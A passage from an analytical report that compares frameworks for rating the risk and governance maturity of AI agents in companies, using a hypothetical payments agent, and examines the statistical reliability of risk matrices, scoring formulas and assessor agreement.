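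McKinsey also found that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without it. Organisations that spent $25 million or more also scored higher. Larger or more careful companies may assign clear ownership, spend more and score higher, so neither result shows what caused the difference. Clear ownership is also part of good governance, so its link to a higher governance score is unsurprising.

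McKinsey doesn't report whether organisations with higher scores had fewer incidents. About 8% of respondents, or roughly 40 organisations, reported an AI-related incident, which would leave few to compare at each level. Prakash and colleagues say no real-world data yet exist for fleets of agents under their framework. The case that maturity reduces incidents therefore rests mainly on reasoning and simulation. The reasoning is plausible, because a company can't revoke the credentials of an agent it doesn't know about.

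A useful field study would rate many companies at the start and follow their incidents for a year or more. It would need to adjust for how many agents each company runs and what those agents can do. It would also need to look for incidents independently, because well-governed companies probably detect and report more of them, while a company with no logs could report none and appear safest.

### Whether the governance suits the agent

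Even accurate scores may be based on the wrong things. Telukunta and colleagues object that maturity models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation uses them, but not whether those activities suit its agents. They argue that agents fail in different ways at four scales and that each scale needs its own methods.

| Scale | Source of methods | Example for the manufacturer |
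|---|---|---|
| One agent | Control theory, which uses feedback to keep a system within limits | A program stops repeated attempts to pay the same invoice |
| Several interacting agents | The study of complex adaptive systems | One agent's wrong account number spreads through shared records |
| People supervising agents | Cybernetics, the study of regulation and control | Clerks get more drafts than they can check |
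| A large fleet | Site reliability engineering, which keeps large computer systems running | The company reduces autonomy when errors exceed a set allowance |

The objection is strongest for human review. Suppose two clerks each spend eight hours a day reviewing an agent's drafts. If they share 200 drafts, they have nearly five minutes for each. If the agent's workload grows to 2,000 drafts, they have about 29 seconds. The approval step still exists and everyone still uses it, so a score based on activities might not change even though the review has become much weaker.

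Telukunta and colleagues propose that oversight is adequate only if people's capacity, multiplied by the help they get from tools, at least matches the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. Software that sent the clerks only the most doubtful tenth of the drafts would restore their five minutes, provided it identified those drafts correctly. But variety is harder to measure than volume. A thousand routine invoices may need less attention than ten unusual ones, and the condition doesn't give the manufacturer an obvious way to measure that difference.

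The researchers also scored 35 publicly described deployments from 0 to 1 at each of the four scales. The average was 0.18, which made the deployments look immature at every scale, but controls on interacting agents were missing altogether and scored 0 in every deployment. The index that gives 60% of the weight to the lowest score averaged 0.07, and all 35 deployments fell in its lowest band, below 0.25.

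This is weaker evidence about practice than it appears. The researchers relied on public documents such as case studies and job advertisements, and counted anything undocumented as absent, although companies have little reason to publish details of their controls. They also used the 3/*n* rule to conclude that fewer than 8.6% of such deployments have controls on interacting agents. That rule requires a random sample, but they applied it to a set of published success stories.

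A rule based on the lowest score can also penalise an agent for lacking a safeguard it doesn't need. Telukunta and colleagues describe the deployments as running "multi-agent or tool-using systems", but an agent that uses tools may never interact with another agent. Version B could score 0 for interaction controls because it works alone. An assessor should be able to mark an area as not applicable, with a reason, as ARC allows for its dimensions.

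The objection also partly applies to their own scoring. They rate each scale by how many types of control an organisation can show evidence for, so they are largely counting the controls that exist. Their list better matches the ways agents fail, but someone still has to judge whether each control is strong enough for a particular agent.

### Grading the evidence separately

Naik and colleagues address a narrower problem, how to distinguish a safeguard that someone has described from one that someone has seen working. Their AgentStripes model rates one released version of an agent, not the organisation behind it. It covers 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run that would otherwise continue indefinitely. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for its evidence, which ranges from documentation to independent testing.

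These ratings produce a score weighted by severity. Every 12.5 points earns one stripe, up to seven, but each level also has minimum requirements that apply whatever the score. An agent can earn its first two stripes through documentation and code. From the third stripe on, the developer must show the safety behaviours in actual runs.

An organisation could grade the evidence for its governance in the same way. For the manufacturer, the difference might look like this.

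| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The register lists every agent | A policy requires registration | A search of logins and access records finds no unlisted agents |
| Staff can stop the payments agent | A written procedure names the person to call | In an unannounced drill, staff revoke its credentials in four minutes |
| Clerks review each draft | The software has an approval button | Clerks catch 48 of 50 planted errors |

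INFORMS describes documented kill switches that nobody has tried under realistic conditions. A manufacturer with such a switch could rate its control over its agents highly, but its board would know from the weak evidence grade not to rely on that rating.

Naik and colleagues tried the model on 30 public code repositories, using only code and documentation, which limited each agent to at most two stripes. Seventeen agents received one stripe and one received two. The other twelve were left undecided because the judges had not seen the files they needed. Reporting a level as undecided is more honest than counting missing evidence as zero, and it helps the assessor see what to request.

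The judges were language models, and fixed rules turned their ratings into levels. When they judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. The judges were consistent, but they could be making the same mistakes each time. The researchers also revised the rules after seeing the first results, and they have not yet tested whether agents with more stripes fail less often.

When the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. A developer who chose the evidence could therefore influence the level without changing the agent. The manufacturer should let the assessor decide which records to inspect, especially when the team that wants version A approved also keeps the records.

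## Grids that set an agent's stakes against its governance

Whether a maturity level is good enough depends on what the agent can do. A written policy and a monthly log check may be enough for an agent that books meeting rooms, but under the same controls, version A could pay a forger for weeks before anyone read the log. Some instruments therefore compare a rating of the stakes, meaning how much harm a failure could do, with a rating of the governance behind the agent. A use is high-risk when the stakes are too high for the governance in place.

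The FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, applied this idea to cybersecurity years before companies had AI agents. A bank using its *Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2017) rates its inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, on five levels. It then rates its maturity on five levels in each of five areas, such as handling incidents. No single maturity level is correct for every bank, but maturity should generally rise with risk. A bank whose maturity is too low for its risk can strengthen its governance or reduce the risk. The manufacturer can likewise build better monitoring for version A, or run version B until that monitoring is in place.

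The council scheduled the tool's withdrawal for 31 August 2025. OCC's *Cybersecurity* (2024), a notice from the regulator of US national banks, attributes the withdrawal to newer government resources and describes the tool's basic security controls as sound. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence against comparing risk with maturity.

### Yale's eight variables

Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute published a matrix for agents in May 2026. In *Anthropic’s most powerful AI model just exposed a crisis in corporate governance*, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues (2026) list four variables that matter most before deployment and four that matter most afterwards. The right-hand column applies these variables to version A.

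| When | Variable | Question | Version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Transparency | Can people reconstruct how the agent reached a decision? | Yes, if the log links each payment to an invoice and a purchase order |
| Before | Accountability | Who is responsible for a failure, and how do people step in? | The head of accounts payable, who can revoke the agent's credentials |
| Before | Bias | Does the agent systematically disadvantage anyone? | It may query small suppliers' unusual invoices more often and pay them late |
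| Before | Data privacy | How does the organisation protect data that the agent combines without a person checking each transaction? | The agent sees suppliers' bank details and prices |
| After | Reversibility | How much error can the organisation tolerate? | Little, because the money may not come back |
| After | Scope of impact | Does one error affect one transaction or the whole system? | Usually one supplier, but a fault in the supplier records could affect all of them |
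| After | Regulation | How closely do the sector's rules prescribe the controls? | Probably less closely than in banking |
| After | Ease of governing | Does the work divide into separate steps that someone can measure and audit? | Yes: read, match and pay |

Reversibility limits how many errors are acceptable, so version A needs a lower error rate than version B. The scope of impact affects where the controls should go. An auditor can check individual payments for bad matches, but corrupted supplier records need a control on the records themselves.

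In this list, reversibility and scope of impact mainly describe the stakes, while transparency and accountability describe the governance. Regulation does both, since it can make a failure more serious and also supply ready-made controls. Sonnenfeld and colleagues attach no scale or thresholds to the variables, so two managers could give the same eight answers and still disagree about whether version A is ready. The matrix is more useful for guiding that discussion than for producing a rating.

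### Four industries as reference points

A company can also look for the industry it most resembles. Sonnenfeld and colleagues describe four, which they call archetypes.

| Archetype | Conditions | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Extensive regulation, errors that are hard to reverse, and effects limited to single transactions | Extend existing controls to agents, and restrict how they use personal data |
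| Healthcare | Extensive regulation, and consequences for people's wellbeing | Use agents for administration now, and prepare data and human review for clinical work |
| Retail | Little regulation, and reversible errors | Experiment at scale and learn from the results |
| Supply chain and logistics | Errors that spread across a network | Put human checks on the most consequential decisions, log every action and validate data before the agent acts |

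Retailers can learn from an agent's live mistakes with less harm than logistics companies can. If a shopping agent orders the wrong item, the customer can return it. But a logistics agent that misclassifies goods for customs can disrupt carriers, factories and customers within hours, so a review the next day comes too late to prevent the disruption.

The banking advice relies partly on SR 11-7, US guidance on managing models. Regulators had replaced SR 11-7 two weeks earlier with guidance that excludes agentic AI, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks can still build on their other audit and reporting systems, but existing rules fit agents less closely than the archetype suggests.

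The institute's researchers spent six months analysing hundreds of company materials and industry analyses, and held dozens of conversations with senior technology leaders in the US. They covered twelve industries and the public sector. This research is a reasonable basis for describing what companies do, but the institute doesn't test whether companies that follow an archetype's advice have fewer failures. Many of its examples are success stories that report volume. For instance, UPS cleared 90% of 112,000 daily customs packages without manual intervention in September 2025, but this figure doesn't show how many the agents classified correctly.

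Manufacturing was one of the twelve industries but has no archetype. Version A resembles banking because its errors are hard to reverse and usually affect one transaction, but it also resembles retail because it faces few sector-specific AI rules. For organisations that match no archetype, Sonnenfeld and colleagues recommend giving the most weight to reversibility and blast radius. This is probably their best advice for the manufacturer, because it shifts the focus from choosing an industry to the payment limits.

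### Closeness to the customer

The institute's companion classification starts from how directly an agent affects customers. Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues (2026), in *Your trusted advocate or your rebellious Frankenstein*, distinguish three kinds of deployment:

- **Direct:** the customer deals with the agent, as in a support chat.
- **Mediated:** an employee deals with the customer while an agent suggests answers or drafts documents.
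- **Background:** the customer sees only the result, such as a parcel that arrives on time.

Their example of a direct failure is Sam, a support agent at the software company Cursor. In April 2025, Sam told users that their licences worked on only one device. Cursor had no such policy, but customers took the answer as official, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

Sonnenfeld and colleagues support their concern about direct contact with a survey in which 88% of online shoppers who believed they had dealt with AI viewed the experience unfavourably. Customers may be more likely to suspect AI after a bad conversation, so this figure may overstate dissatisfaction with AI. They also report that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose from about 770,000 to over 1.5 million in two years, mostly at firms with high exposure to AI. Complaints stayed flat in areas where people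 remained involved, such as mortgages. This comparison is more informative than the overall rise, but mortgages differ from other financial products in many ways besides their use of AI.

The classification becomes a grid when they add reversibility.

| Quadrant | Typical deployment | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Compound the advantage | Far from the customer, with reversible errors | Deploy quickly |
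| Build the guardrails | Closer to the customer, with manageable errors | Make sure a person can spot and override mistakes |
| Close the gaps | Background or mediated automation whose failures are building up unnoticed | Tighten error controls, and add human review at the riskiest points |
| Wait for maturity | Close to the customer, with errors that are hard to reverse | Hold back, and run pilots in the other quadrants |

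Version A doesn't fit the classification easily. It is a background deployment because the manufacturer's customers never see it, and Sonnenfeld and colleagues describe background failures as recoverable. But a payment to a forger may be lost permanently even if no customer hears about it. Keeping the agent away from customers protects the company's reputation more than its finances. The classification is also built around customers, so it leaves out the suppliers who are in direct contact with the agent through its emails.

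The remaining quadrant, "close the gaps", describes companies that automated faster than they improved their controls, although its position on the grid suggests agents that are far from the customer but make irreversible errors. A deployment can slip into it from "compound the advantage" even if its distance from the customer and the reversibility of its errors stay the same. A manager therefore can't place an agent there from the two axes alone, but the quadrant is still useful because it shows the balance between scale and governance.

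Sonnenfeld and colleagues show how quickly small errors add up. A logistics system that handles 318,000 tracking updates a month with an error rate of 0.5% would affect about 1,600 shipments. At the same rate, an agent making 200 payments a day would get one wrong every day. A manager who followed the advice to deploy quickly wherever the agent is invisible could miss this. But Sonnenfeld and colleagues also advise pausing when a single failure could do great harm and be hard to reverse, and the manufacturer should give that advice priority.

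### Adding stakes and governance together

Hubert Pun, a professor at Ivey Business School in Canada, combines stakes and governance in a single number. The school's *Unlocking AI's Full Potential* (2026) presents the method as a way for boards and senior leaders to assess AI projects in general. None of the method's three dimensions deals specifically with an agent's tools or permissions.

Ivey Business School's *In the AI race the best brakes win* (2026) defines the dimensions. Reversibility is the ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure before it does irreversible harm. Stewardship means that a named individual, not a committee, answers for what the system produces and knows enough to challenge it. Criticality is the potential damage to the company's reputation, finances, customers' safety or regulatory standing. It depends on the use, so the same software can have low criticality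 when summarising an internal meeting and high criticality when drafting a legal disclosure.

In Ivey Business School's *Governance Readiness Diagnostic*, leaders score each dimension from 0 to 1 and combine the scores as follows:

Governance readiness = reversibility + stewardship + (1 − criticality)

The total ranges from 0 to 3. A project that scores below 1.0 is red and should pause. A project that scores from 1.0 to 1.9 is yellow and needs more safeguards before the company expands it. A project that scores 2.0 or above is green if reversibility and stewardship are both at least 0.6. If both are 0.4 or less, the project is red whatever its total.

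Two hypothetical projects show the difficulty with adding these scores.

| Project | Reversibility | Stewardship | Criticality | Calculation | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that runs the whole payroll | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 + 1.0 + 0 = 1.3 | Yellow |
| A tool that summarises internal meetings | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.3 | Red, automatically |

The totals are equal because the payroll agent gets a full point for its excellent steward, while the meeting tool gets 0.8 for its low stakes. The automatic rule then stops the meeting tool and leaves the payroll agent in yellow. Stopping the meeting tool is defensible, since the company can easily name an owner. The payroll agent's result is worrying because yellow restricts only expansion, so an agent with the highest possible stakes and poor means of recovery can keep running at its current size.

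The automatic rule can change the result only for projects with criticality of 0.8 or less. If reversibility and stewardship are both 0.4 or less, they add up to at most 0.8, so any project with criticality above 0.8 already scores less than 1.0 and is red. The rule is worthwhile because it prevents low stakes from hiding an absence of governance, but no equivalent rule prevents good stewardship from hiding high stakes.

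A project with a perfect stewardship score can never be red. Even if its reversibility is 0 and its criticality is 1.0, the total is 1.0, which is yellow. This conflicts with Ivey Business School's own description of the red zone, which includes projects whose recovery is too slow or whose consequences are too significant. The formula is stricter about green, which a project at maximum criticality gets only if its reversibility and stewardship scores are both perfect.

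Pun also defines reversibility differently from ARC, measuring it by the time needed to return a system to a safe state once someone has identified a problem. Suppose the manufacturer scores version A at 0.4 for reversibility, 0.9 for stewardship and 0.5 for criticality, for a total of 1.8. It then practises revoking the agent's credentials until it can do so in four minutes. If that raises reversibility to 0.6, the total reaches 2.0 and version A is green, even though revoking credentials doesn't recover any money. The four minutes also begin only when someone notices the problem, which might be a month after the payment, when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

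Ivey Business School tells leaders to score each project independently and then compare their answers, because wide variation is a warning sign. Comparing scores could expose this ambiguity. An IT manager might give version A 0.8 for reversibility, thinking of how fast the agent can be shut down, while the finance director gives it 0.2, thinking of the money. Discussing why they disagree would be more useful than averaging their scores to 0.5.

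Adding a stakes score to a governance score makes low stakes and good governance interchangeable, but the assessment is meant to establish whether the governance is sufficient for the stakes. An organisation can check this more directly by setting a minimum level of governance for each level of stakes.

### A grid for the payments agent

The following grid is an illustration, not a published instrument, and the cut-offs are invented. The rows are stages of deployment, and the columns rate the governance of the payments agent itself:

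- **Informal:** the agent has no written rules or named owner.
- **Written:** it has both, but following the rules depends on staff.
- **Enforced:** software or the bank also blocks actions outside the agent's limits.
- **Monitored:** staff also watch payments in real time and have practised stopping the agent.

| Stage | Informal | Written | Enforced | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, with no real payments | Go | Go | Go | Go |
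| Version B, drafts only | Stop | Go | Go | Go |
| Limited trial, up to £500 without review | Stop | Stop | Go | Go |
| Version A, up to £5,000 without review | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |

The stages can stand in for stakes because each one gives this agent more authority over money. They wouldn't work across unrelated agents. A two-week pilot with unrestricted bank credentials has much higher stakes than a meeting-notes tool that the whole company uses, even though the pilot is at an earlier stage.

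Suppose the manufacturer runs version B in January with written rules, which the grid allows. The drafts are accurate, so the company starts the limited trial in April and moves to version A in July. Each step seems modest and the agent's record is clean, but the rules are still only written. The deployment has moved down two rows without moving right, so its governance is now two levels too low. The clean record is evidence of the agent's accuracy, but the company still has no bank-enforced limit or practised way to stop the payments.

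The grid would not show growth within a stage, such as a rise in version B's workload that leaves the clerks too little time to check each draft. The manufacturer could write a maximum volume into each row and treat exceeding it as a move to the next stage.

Managers can also use the comparison to decide where to spend money first. The levels in this example are again hypothetical.

| Agent | Governance it has | Governance it needs | Shortfall |
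|---|---|---|---|
| Payments agent in the limited trial | Written | Enforced | One level |
| Meeting-notes agent | Informal | Written | One level |
| Agent that gives customers refunds of up to £100 | Enforced | Enforced | None |
| Agent that resets passwords | Monitored | Enforced | None |

The payments agent and the meeting-notes agent are both one level short on governance, but the payments agent should come first because it could lose £5,000 a day. It most urgently needs a limit that the bank enforces, and the manufacturer can return to version B until that is in place. The meeting-notes agent needs only a named owner and a page of rules, so there is little reason to delay those either. The password agent has more monitoring than it needs. If the staff and software that monitor it could also monitor payments, the manufacturer might not have to pay for a second system when it wants to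 move to version A.

### Mistaking the company's rating for the agent's

The grid gives the wrong answer if a manager fills in the column from a company-wide maturity rating. Suppose the manufacturer has ten agents, nine of which run on a central platform that enforces their limits. The finance team bought the payments agent separately, and its £500 limit exists only in the prompt. Because 90% of its agents have enforced limits, the company might rate itself "enforced". The grid would then allow the limited trial, even though the payments agent's own rating is "written", for which the answer is to stop.

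FFIEC avoided part of this problem by rating maturity separately for each area, with no overall level. A bank reached a level only by meeting every applicable requirement in it and in the levels below. FFIEC was less strict about risk. A bank could rate its overall risk as moderate if most of its activities were moderate, even if its wire transfers were at the highest level, although managers could also consider whether one category posed additional risk. Averaging can hide an agent's high stakes as well as its weak safeguards.

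A company-wide rating is still informative about safeguards that the agent shares. For example, a central team that can revoke any agent's access within minutes helps protect the payments agent if the team controls its bank credentials, but not if the finance team got those credentials directly from the bank. The assessor therefore has to check whether each safeguard applies to the agent in question.

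A low governance rating can also make an agent look riskier than it is. A company with no AI policy might have an agent whose bank account never holds more than £1,000, which limits the loss however poor the company's general governance is. That limit still matters, although the company's low rating would be a reason to doubt that anyone will maintain it.

### Mistaking the industry for the use

An industry label can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a retailer, a hospital and a bank all buy version A with the same £5,000 limit, so that a forged invoice could cost each of them £5,000. The retail archetype would encourage the retailer to experiment at scale, on the grounds that errors in retail are reversible. The hospital could treat supplier payments as administration and go ahead now, while the bank would first extend its existing controls to the agent.

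The retailer's position is the most misleading. Its customers' errors are reversible because it has a system for returns and refunds, which a forger lacks. Sonnenfeld and colleagues acknowledge some of this variation by separating administrative from clinical work in healthcare and warning that retailers' supplier-side failures, such as in pricing or inventory, can spread. These exceptions suggest that how an agent is used often matters more than the industry it is used in.

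An organisation's industry helps determine which laws apply and which other companies have faced the same problem. A hospital may also suffer more than a retailer if the agent wrongly withholds a payment and a supplier stops delivering medicines. But an assessor would find that risk by asking what the hospital buys through the agent, since a late payment for office furniture wouldn't harm patients.

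## How far the ratings can be trusted as measurements

Even if a retailer looks beyond its industry category to what its agent does, it still has to turn those actions into scores. The scores can mislead if an assessor picks the wrong level, or if a formula combines well-chosen levels into totals that rank the risks in the wrong order.

### Why arithmetic on levels can mislead

On an ordinal scale, the steps between levels can be very unequal. Suppose the manufacturer rates each risk from 1 to 5 for its likelihood over the next year and from 1 to 5 for its impact, then multiplies the two ratings. A likelihood rating of 3 means 10–30%, and 4 means 30–60%. An impact rating of 2 means a loss of £10,000–100,000, and 3 means £100,000–1 million.

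| Hypothetical risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payments | 60% (level 4) | £99,000 (level 2) | 8 | £59,400 |
| A forged invoice | 11% (level 3) | £110,000 (level 3) | 9 | £12,100 |

The expected loss (probability multiplied by amount) is about five times as large for the duplicate payments as for the forged invoice, yet the duplicate payments score lower, even though the assessor put both risks in the correct bands. An extra £11,000 raised the forged invoice by one level of impact, while a probability more than five times as high raised the duplicate payments by only one level of likelihood.

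Both risks are near the edges of their bands, so the example is extreme. In the middle of the bands the ranking is right: a 45% chance of losing £55,000 costs about £25,000 on average, and a 20% chance of losing £550,000 costs £110,000. But a risk scored 3 for both likelihood and impact can have an expected loss of £10,000 to £300,000, while one scored 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact can have an expected loss of £3,000 to £60,000. When both losses fall where these ranges overlap, readers can't tell from the scores which is larger.

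### Cox's analysis of risk matrices

Many organisations plot likelihood against impact on a coloured grid, called a risk matrix, in which green cells are acceptable and red ones call for action. Cox (2008) estimates in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

Cox's minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that every risk in a red cell has a larger expected loss than every risk in a green one. If the lowest likelihood band starts at zero, each of its cells includes risks so unlikely that their expected loss is close to zero. None of those cells can then be red, so a company that colours "rare but catastrophic" red breaks the requirement.

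The company may still have a good reason to fear a 1% chance of a £1 million loss more than a certain loss of £10,000. The expected losses are equal, but losing £1 million might bankrupt it.

Cox's most damaging result is that a risk grid can rank risks worse than random ordering would when the likely risks are mild and the rare ones are severe. In his example, probability and impact each run from 0 to 1, the grid divides both at 0.5, and the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.40 and impact 0.35 is low on both, so it is green, with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with probability 0.65 and impact 0.10 is high on probability, so it gets the middle colour, but its expected loss is 0.065. Every risk in the middle colour has a lower expected loss than every green one.

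Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that it is quite common for severe outcomes to be less likely than mild ones. The payments agent roughly fits this pattern, since confusing two suppliers is likely and fairly cheap, while stolen credentials are unlikely but could empty the account. Good safety work can strengthen the pattern by making the worst failures rarer. The same grid would work much better where severe failures are also more likely.

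Later critics also found problems in practice. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the papers it examined had inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Better colouring would fix that, but not the overlap between cells. Defenders reply that a matrix keeps workshops focused and prompts discussion, and that critics judge it without considering the information its users bring. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) suggests that matrices are popular because they look simple and seem proven, so people stop questioning them. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, which weakens the defenders' case as well.

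### How often assessors agree

If two careful people give the same agent different scores, at least one score is wrong or the rubric is ambiguous. The simplest measure is how often they match, but some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa also accounts for how far apart the scores are. With linear weights, a gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much.

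In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls from 0 to 3 in each of two open-source AI projects. Of the 30 pairs of scores, 18 matched, 11 were one level apart and one was two levels apart.

| Weights | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
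| Linear | 0.43 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.73 |

The same scores can therefore look mediocre or good, depending on the weights. Quadratic weights suit a scale on which neighbouring levels have similar consequences. They penalise one-level disagreements too lightly for ARC, where the step from 2 to 3 moves an agent into the top tier. Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a quadratic kappa of 0.74 for two people's ratings of seven items, and agreement on one more item would have raised it to 0.87.

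*Tough Decisions?* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest published test of agreement on AI risk tiers. Sixteen people each sorted eight AI systems into the four risk classes of the draft EU AI Act, the first four unaided and the other four with a guide based on a decision tree. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but allows for more than two assessors.

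| Participants | Obvious cases, unaided | Obvious cases, with guide | Hard cases, unaided | Hard cases, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with legal backgrounds | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 9 with technical backgrounds | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| All 16 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The guide helped technical staff with textbook cases, but agreement on hard cases fell almost to chance. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few people and cases, and everyone used the guide second, so practice may have affected the results. The hard cases matter most, because people can recognise an easy case, such as a low-risk spam filter, without a rubric. In *AI Act* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI could not clearly classify 40% of 106 business systems under the drafts, including seven of the ten used in accounting and finance.

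Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. In *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), eight raters assessed threats to a protocol that shopping agents use to pay. The raters filled in the components of OWASP's AIVSS score, and the researchers calculated the severity bands. Across 25 threats, pairs of raters' scores fell in the same band 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.80, with a wide 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.98. But each rater was given a specific attack and a fixed system design, had practised on two examples, and could disagree about several components without changing the band. An assessor who rates a whole deployment must first decide which failures to consider.

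Experts can also disagree because they hold different principles. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's responses about mental health. Agreement (alpha) was about zero for both severity and likelihood, and the experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Their ratings reflected their different clinical approaches, so more careful reading would not have removed the disagreement.

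No published study appears to have tested whether independent assessors place the same agent deployment in the same tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret ARC differently, but do not report measuring how much. Naik and colleagues examined agent maturity, readiness and governance models and found no figures in any of them on how closely assessors agree when assigning levels. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found a similar gap in tests of the agents themselves, with 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents giving no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Until someone tests agreement between assessors, the manufacturer should expect them to agree about its meeting-notes tool and disagree about version A.

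### One wrong score out of twelve

ARC's rule that a single 3 puts an agent in the top tier also turns a small error rate on each dimension into a large one for the tier. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of the twelve dimensions, independently of the others, an agent with no high-risk property has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of being placed in the top tier.

Suppose a company has 100 agents, of which 20 have exactly one high-risk property. At the same error rate in both directions, the rule puts about 19 of those 20 in the top tier, along with about 37 of the other 80, so only about a third of the agents in that tier belong there.

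The rule rarely misses a dangerous agent. An agent whose true rating is 3 on one dimension stays out of the top tier only if the assessor underrates that dimension and overrates none of the others, which happens about 3% of the time. That makes it worth accepting some agents wrongly placed in the top tier if the tier requires only a colleague's review, but those errors are expensive if it requires third-party validation.

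In practice, errors are seldom independent. A strict assessor may overrate many dimensions of the same agent, which would concentrate the mistakes in fewer agents and lower the 46% towards 5%. Whatever the exact share, it grows with every dimension added to the rubric.

In an extreme case, Huang and colleagues let the weakest related control decide how feasible each of 54 attack techniques was. Every technique in all five projects got the worst rating, and strengthening several controls did not change the ratings. They suggest trying a rule on a few representative projects first, and treating it as too strict if, in most of those projects, over 90% of the ratings are at the maximum. The manufacturer could likewise score its existing agents before adopting ARC, to see whether they fall into more than one tier.

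### Teams that score themselves

The people who know an agent best are usually those who want it approved, and under a highest-score rule they can see exactly which answers to dispute. Version A's team could argue that the agent only submits payment instructions, which the bank executes, and that the banking software is an internal system. If these arguments were accepted, the agent's two scores of 3 would fall to 2 and it would drop to Tier 2, although it could still send the forger the same amount of money.

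This can happen without anyone lying. Each argument is at least debatable, and a team under deadline tends to believe the convenient interpretation. The leaders surveyed were confident about their agents' access, though most had not done the work to ensure it, which suggests that even sincere confidence is unreliable.

Bias can also push ratings up. appliedAI assumed that companies unsure of an AI system's legal class would choose high-risk to be safe, while people in the EU institutions placed most of the unclear cases lower. A company that fears a fine has a reason to score high. Under most internal rubrics, though, a team faces only a delayed launch, so it has a reason to score low.

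The size of this bias in agent ratings is unknown. Hanif's participants classified sample cases and Aviv's raters scored someone else's protocol, so neither group stood to gain from a low score. A company could check its own records for the bias. It should reopen the assessments if many agents score just below the cut-off for outside validation and few just above it, or if teams consistently give lower scores than independent reviewers do.

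### When rough sorting is enough

Supporters of rubrics can accept most of this and reply that tiers are meant to identify which agents need a long discussion, and to make sure the discussion covers reversibility and access as well as cost savings. On this view, nobody should read a tier as an estimate.

This defence works when the groups are far apart and mistakes are easy to correct. Dayos sorted its IT tickets into those the agent handles alone, those that need an engineer's approval and those the agent may not touch. Password resets and security changes differ so much that a rating one level off on one question would probably not cause one to be mistaken for the other. Reviewers also audit some of the tickets that the agent handles alone.

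The defence that the ratings' value lies in the discussion they prompt fails when an organisation treats a tier as precise. If a tier automatically triggers the release of payment credentials, it determines the decision, whatever its designers intended. The defence also doesn't justify telling a board that average agent risk fell from 2.1 to 1.9, or giving an agent that scores 36 three times the budget of one that scores 12. The organisation also has to hold the discussion, which doesn't happen when one person fills in the form alone.

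### Making the scores more reliable

Clear descriptions of each level, or anchors, are the usual remedy. In ARC, "partially reversible" could become "we recovered at least 90% of misdirected payments last year". The best evidence for anchors comes from tasks where raters have something definite to look for. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compares AI judges that looked for risks in medical answers. Their agreement on severity (alpha) was 0.53–0.71 where explicit wording, such as a stated dose, signalled the risk, but 0.19–0.31 where they needed clinical judgement. People may respond differently, but Hanif's hard cases suggest a similar pattern.

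It also helps to test a rubric's wording before relying on it. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes how engineers revised a rulebook after a trial and then used it to label the causes of service failures. When 31 incidents were independently relabelled, agreement was high (kappa 0.89). Causes of past failures are easier to check than future risks, so agreement on a risk rubric will probably be lower. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner watched 11 employees of a large company classify their own AI systems under the EU AI Act. Several misclassified their systems because they answered a question about intended use by imagining possible misuse. A short trial with a few teams could catch that kind of misunderstanding.

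Requiring evidence for each score addresses a different source of error. Huang and colleagues' assessors disagreed mainly where a document described a control but no file showed it working. In doubtful cases, the researchers gave the control the lower score. The manufacturer could apply the same rule to version A and give no credit for the £5,000 limit without a record of the bank rejecting a payment above it. All assessors should also see the same records, since different evidence changed many of the levels in the trial by Naik and colleagues.

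A second assessor who scores independently can reveal errors that the first would miss. If the company counted a 3 only when both assessors gave one, and their errors were independent, the share of agents wrongly elevated would fall from 46% to 3%. But the company would then miss more true 3s, since either assessor could overlook one. It is safer to have the two explain each difference in their scores to the risk owner, who then decides.

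The company should also keep both original sets of scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a panel that scored agent platforms but did not keep each person's ratings, so nobody could calculate how closely its members agreed. It also warns of the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores on unrelated dimensions. Scoring all the agents on one dimension before moving to the next might reduce this effect.

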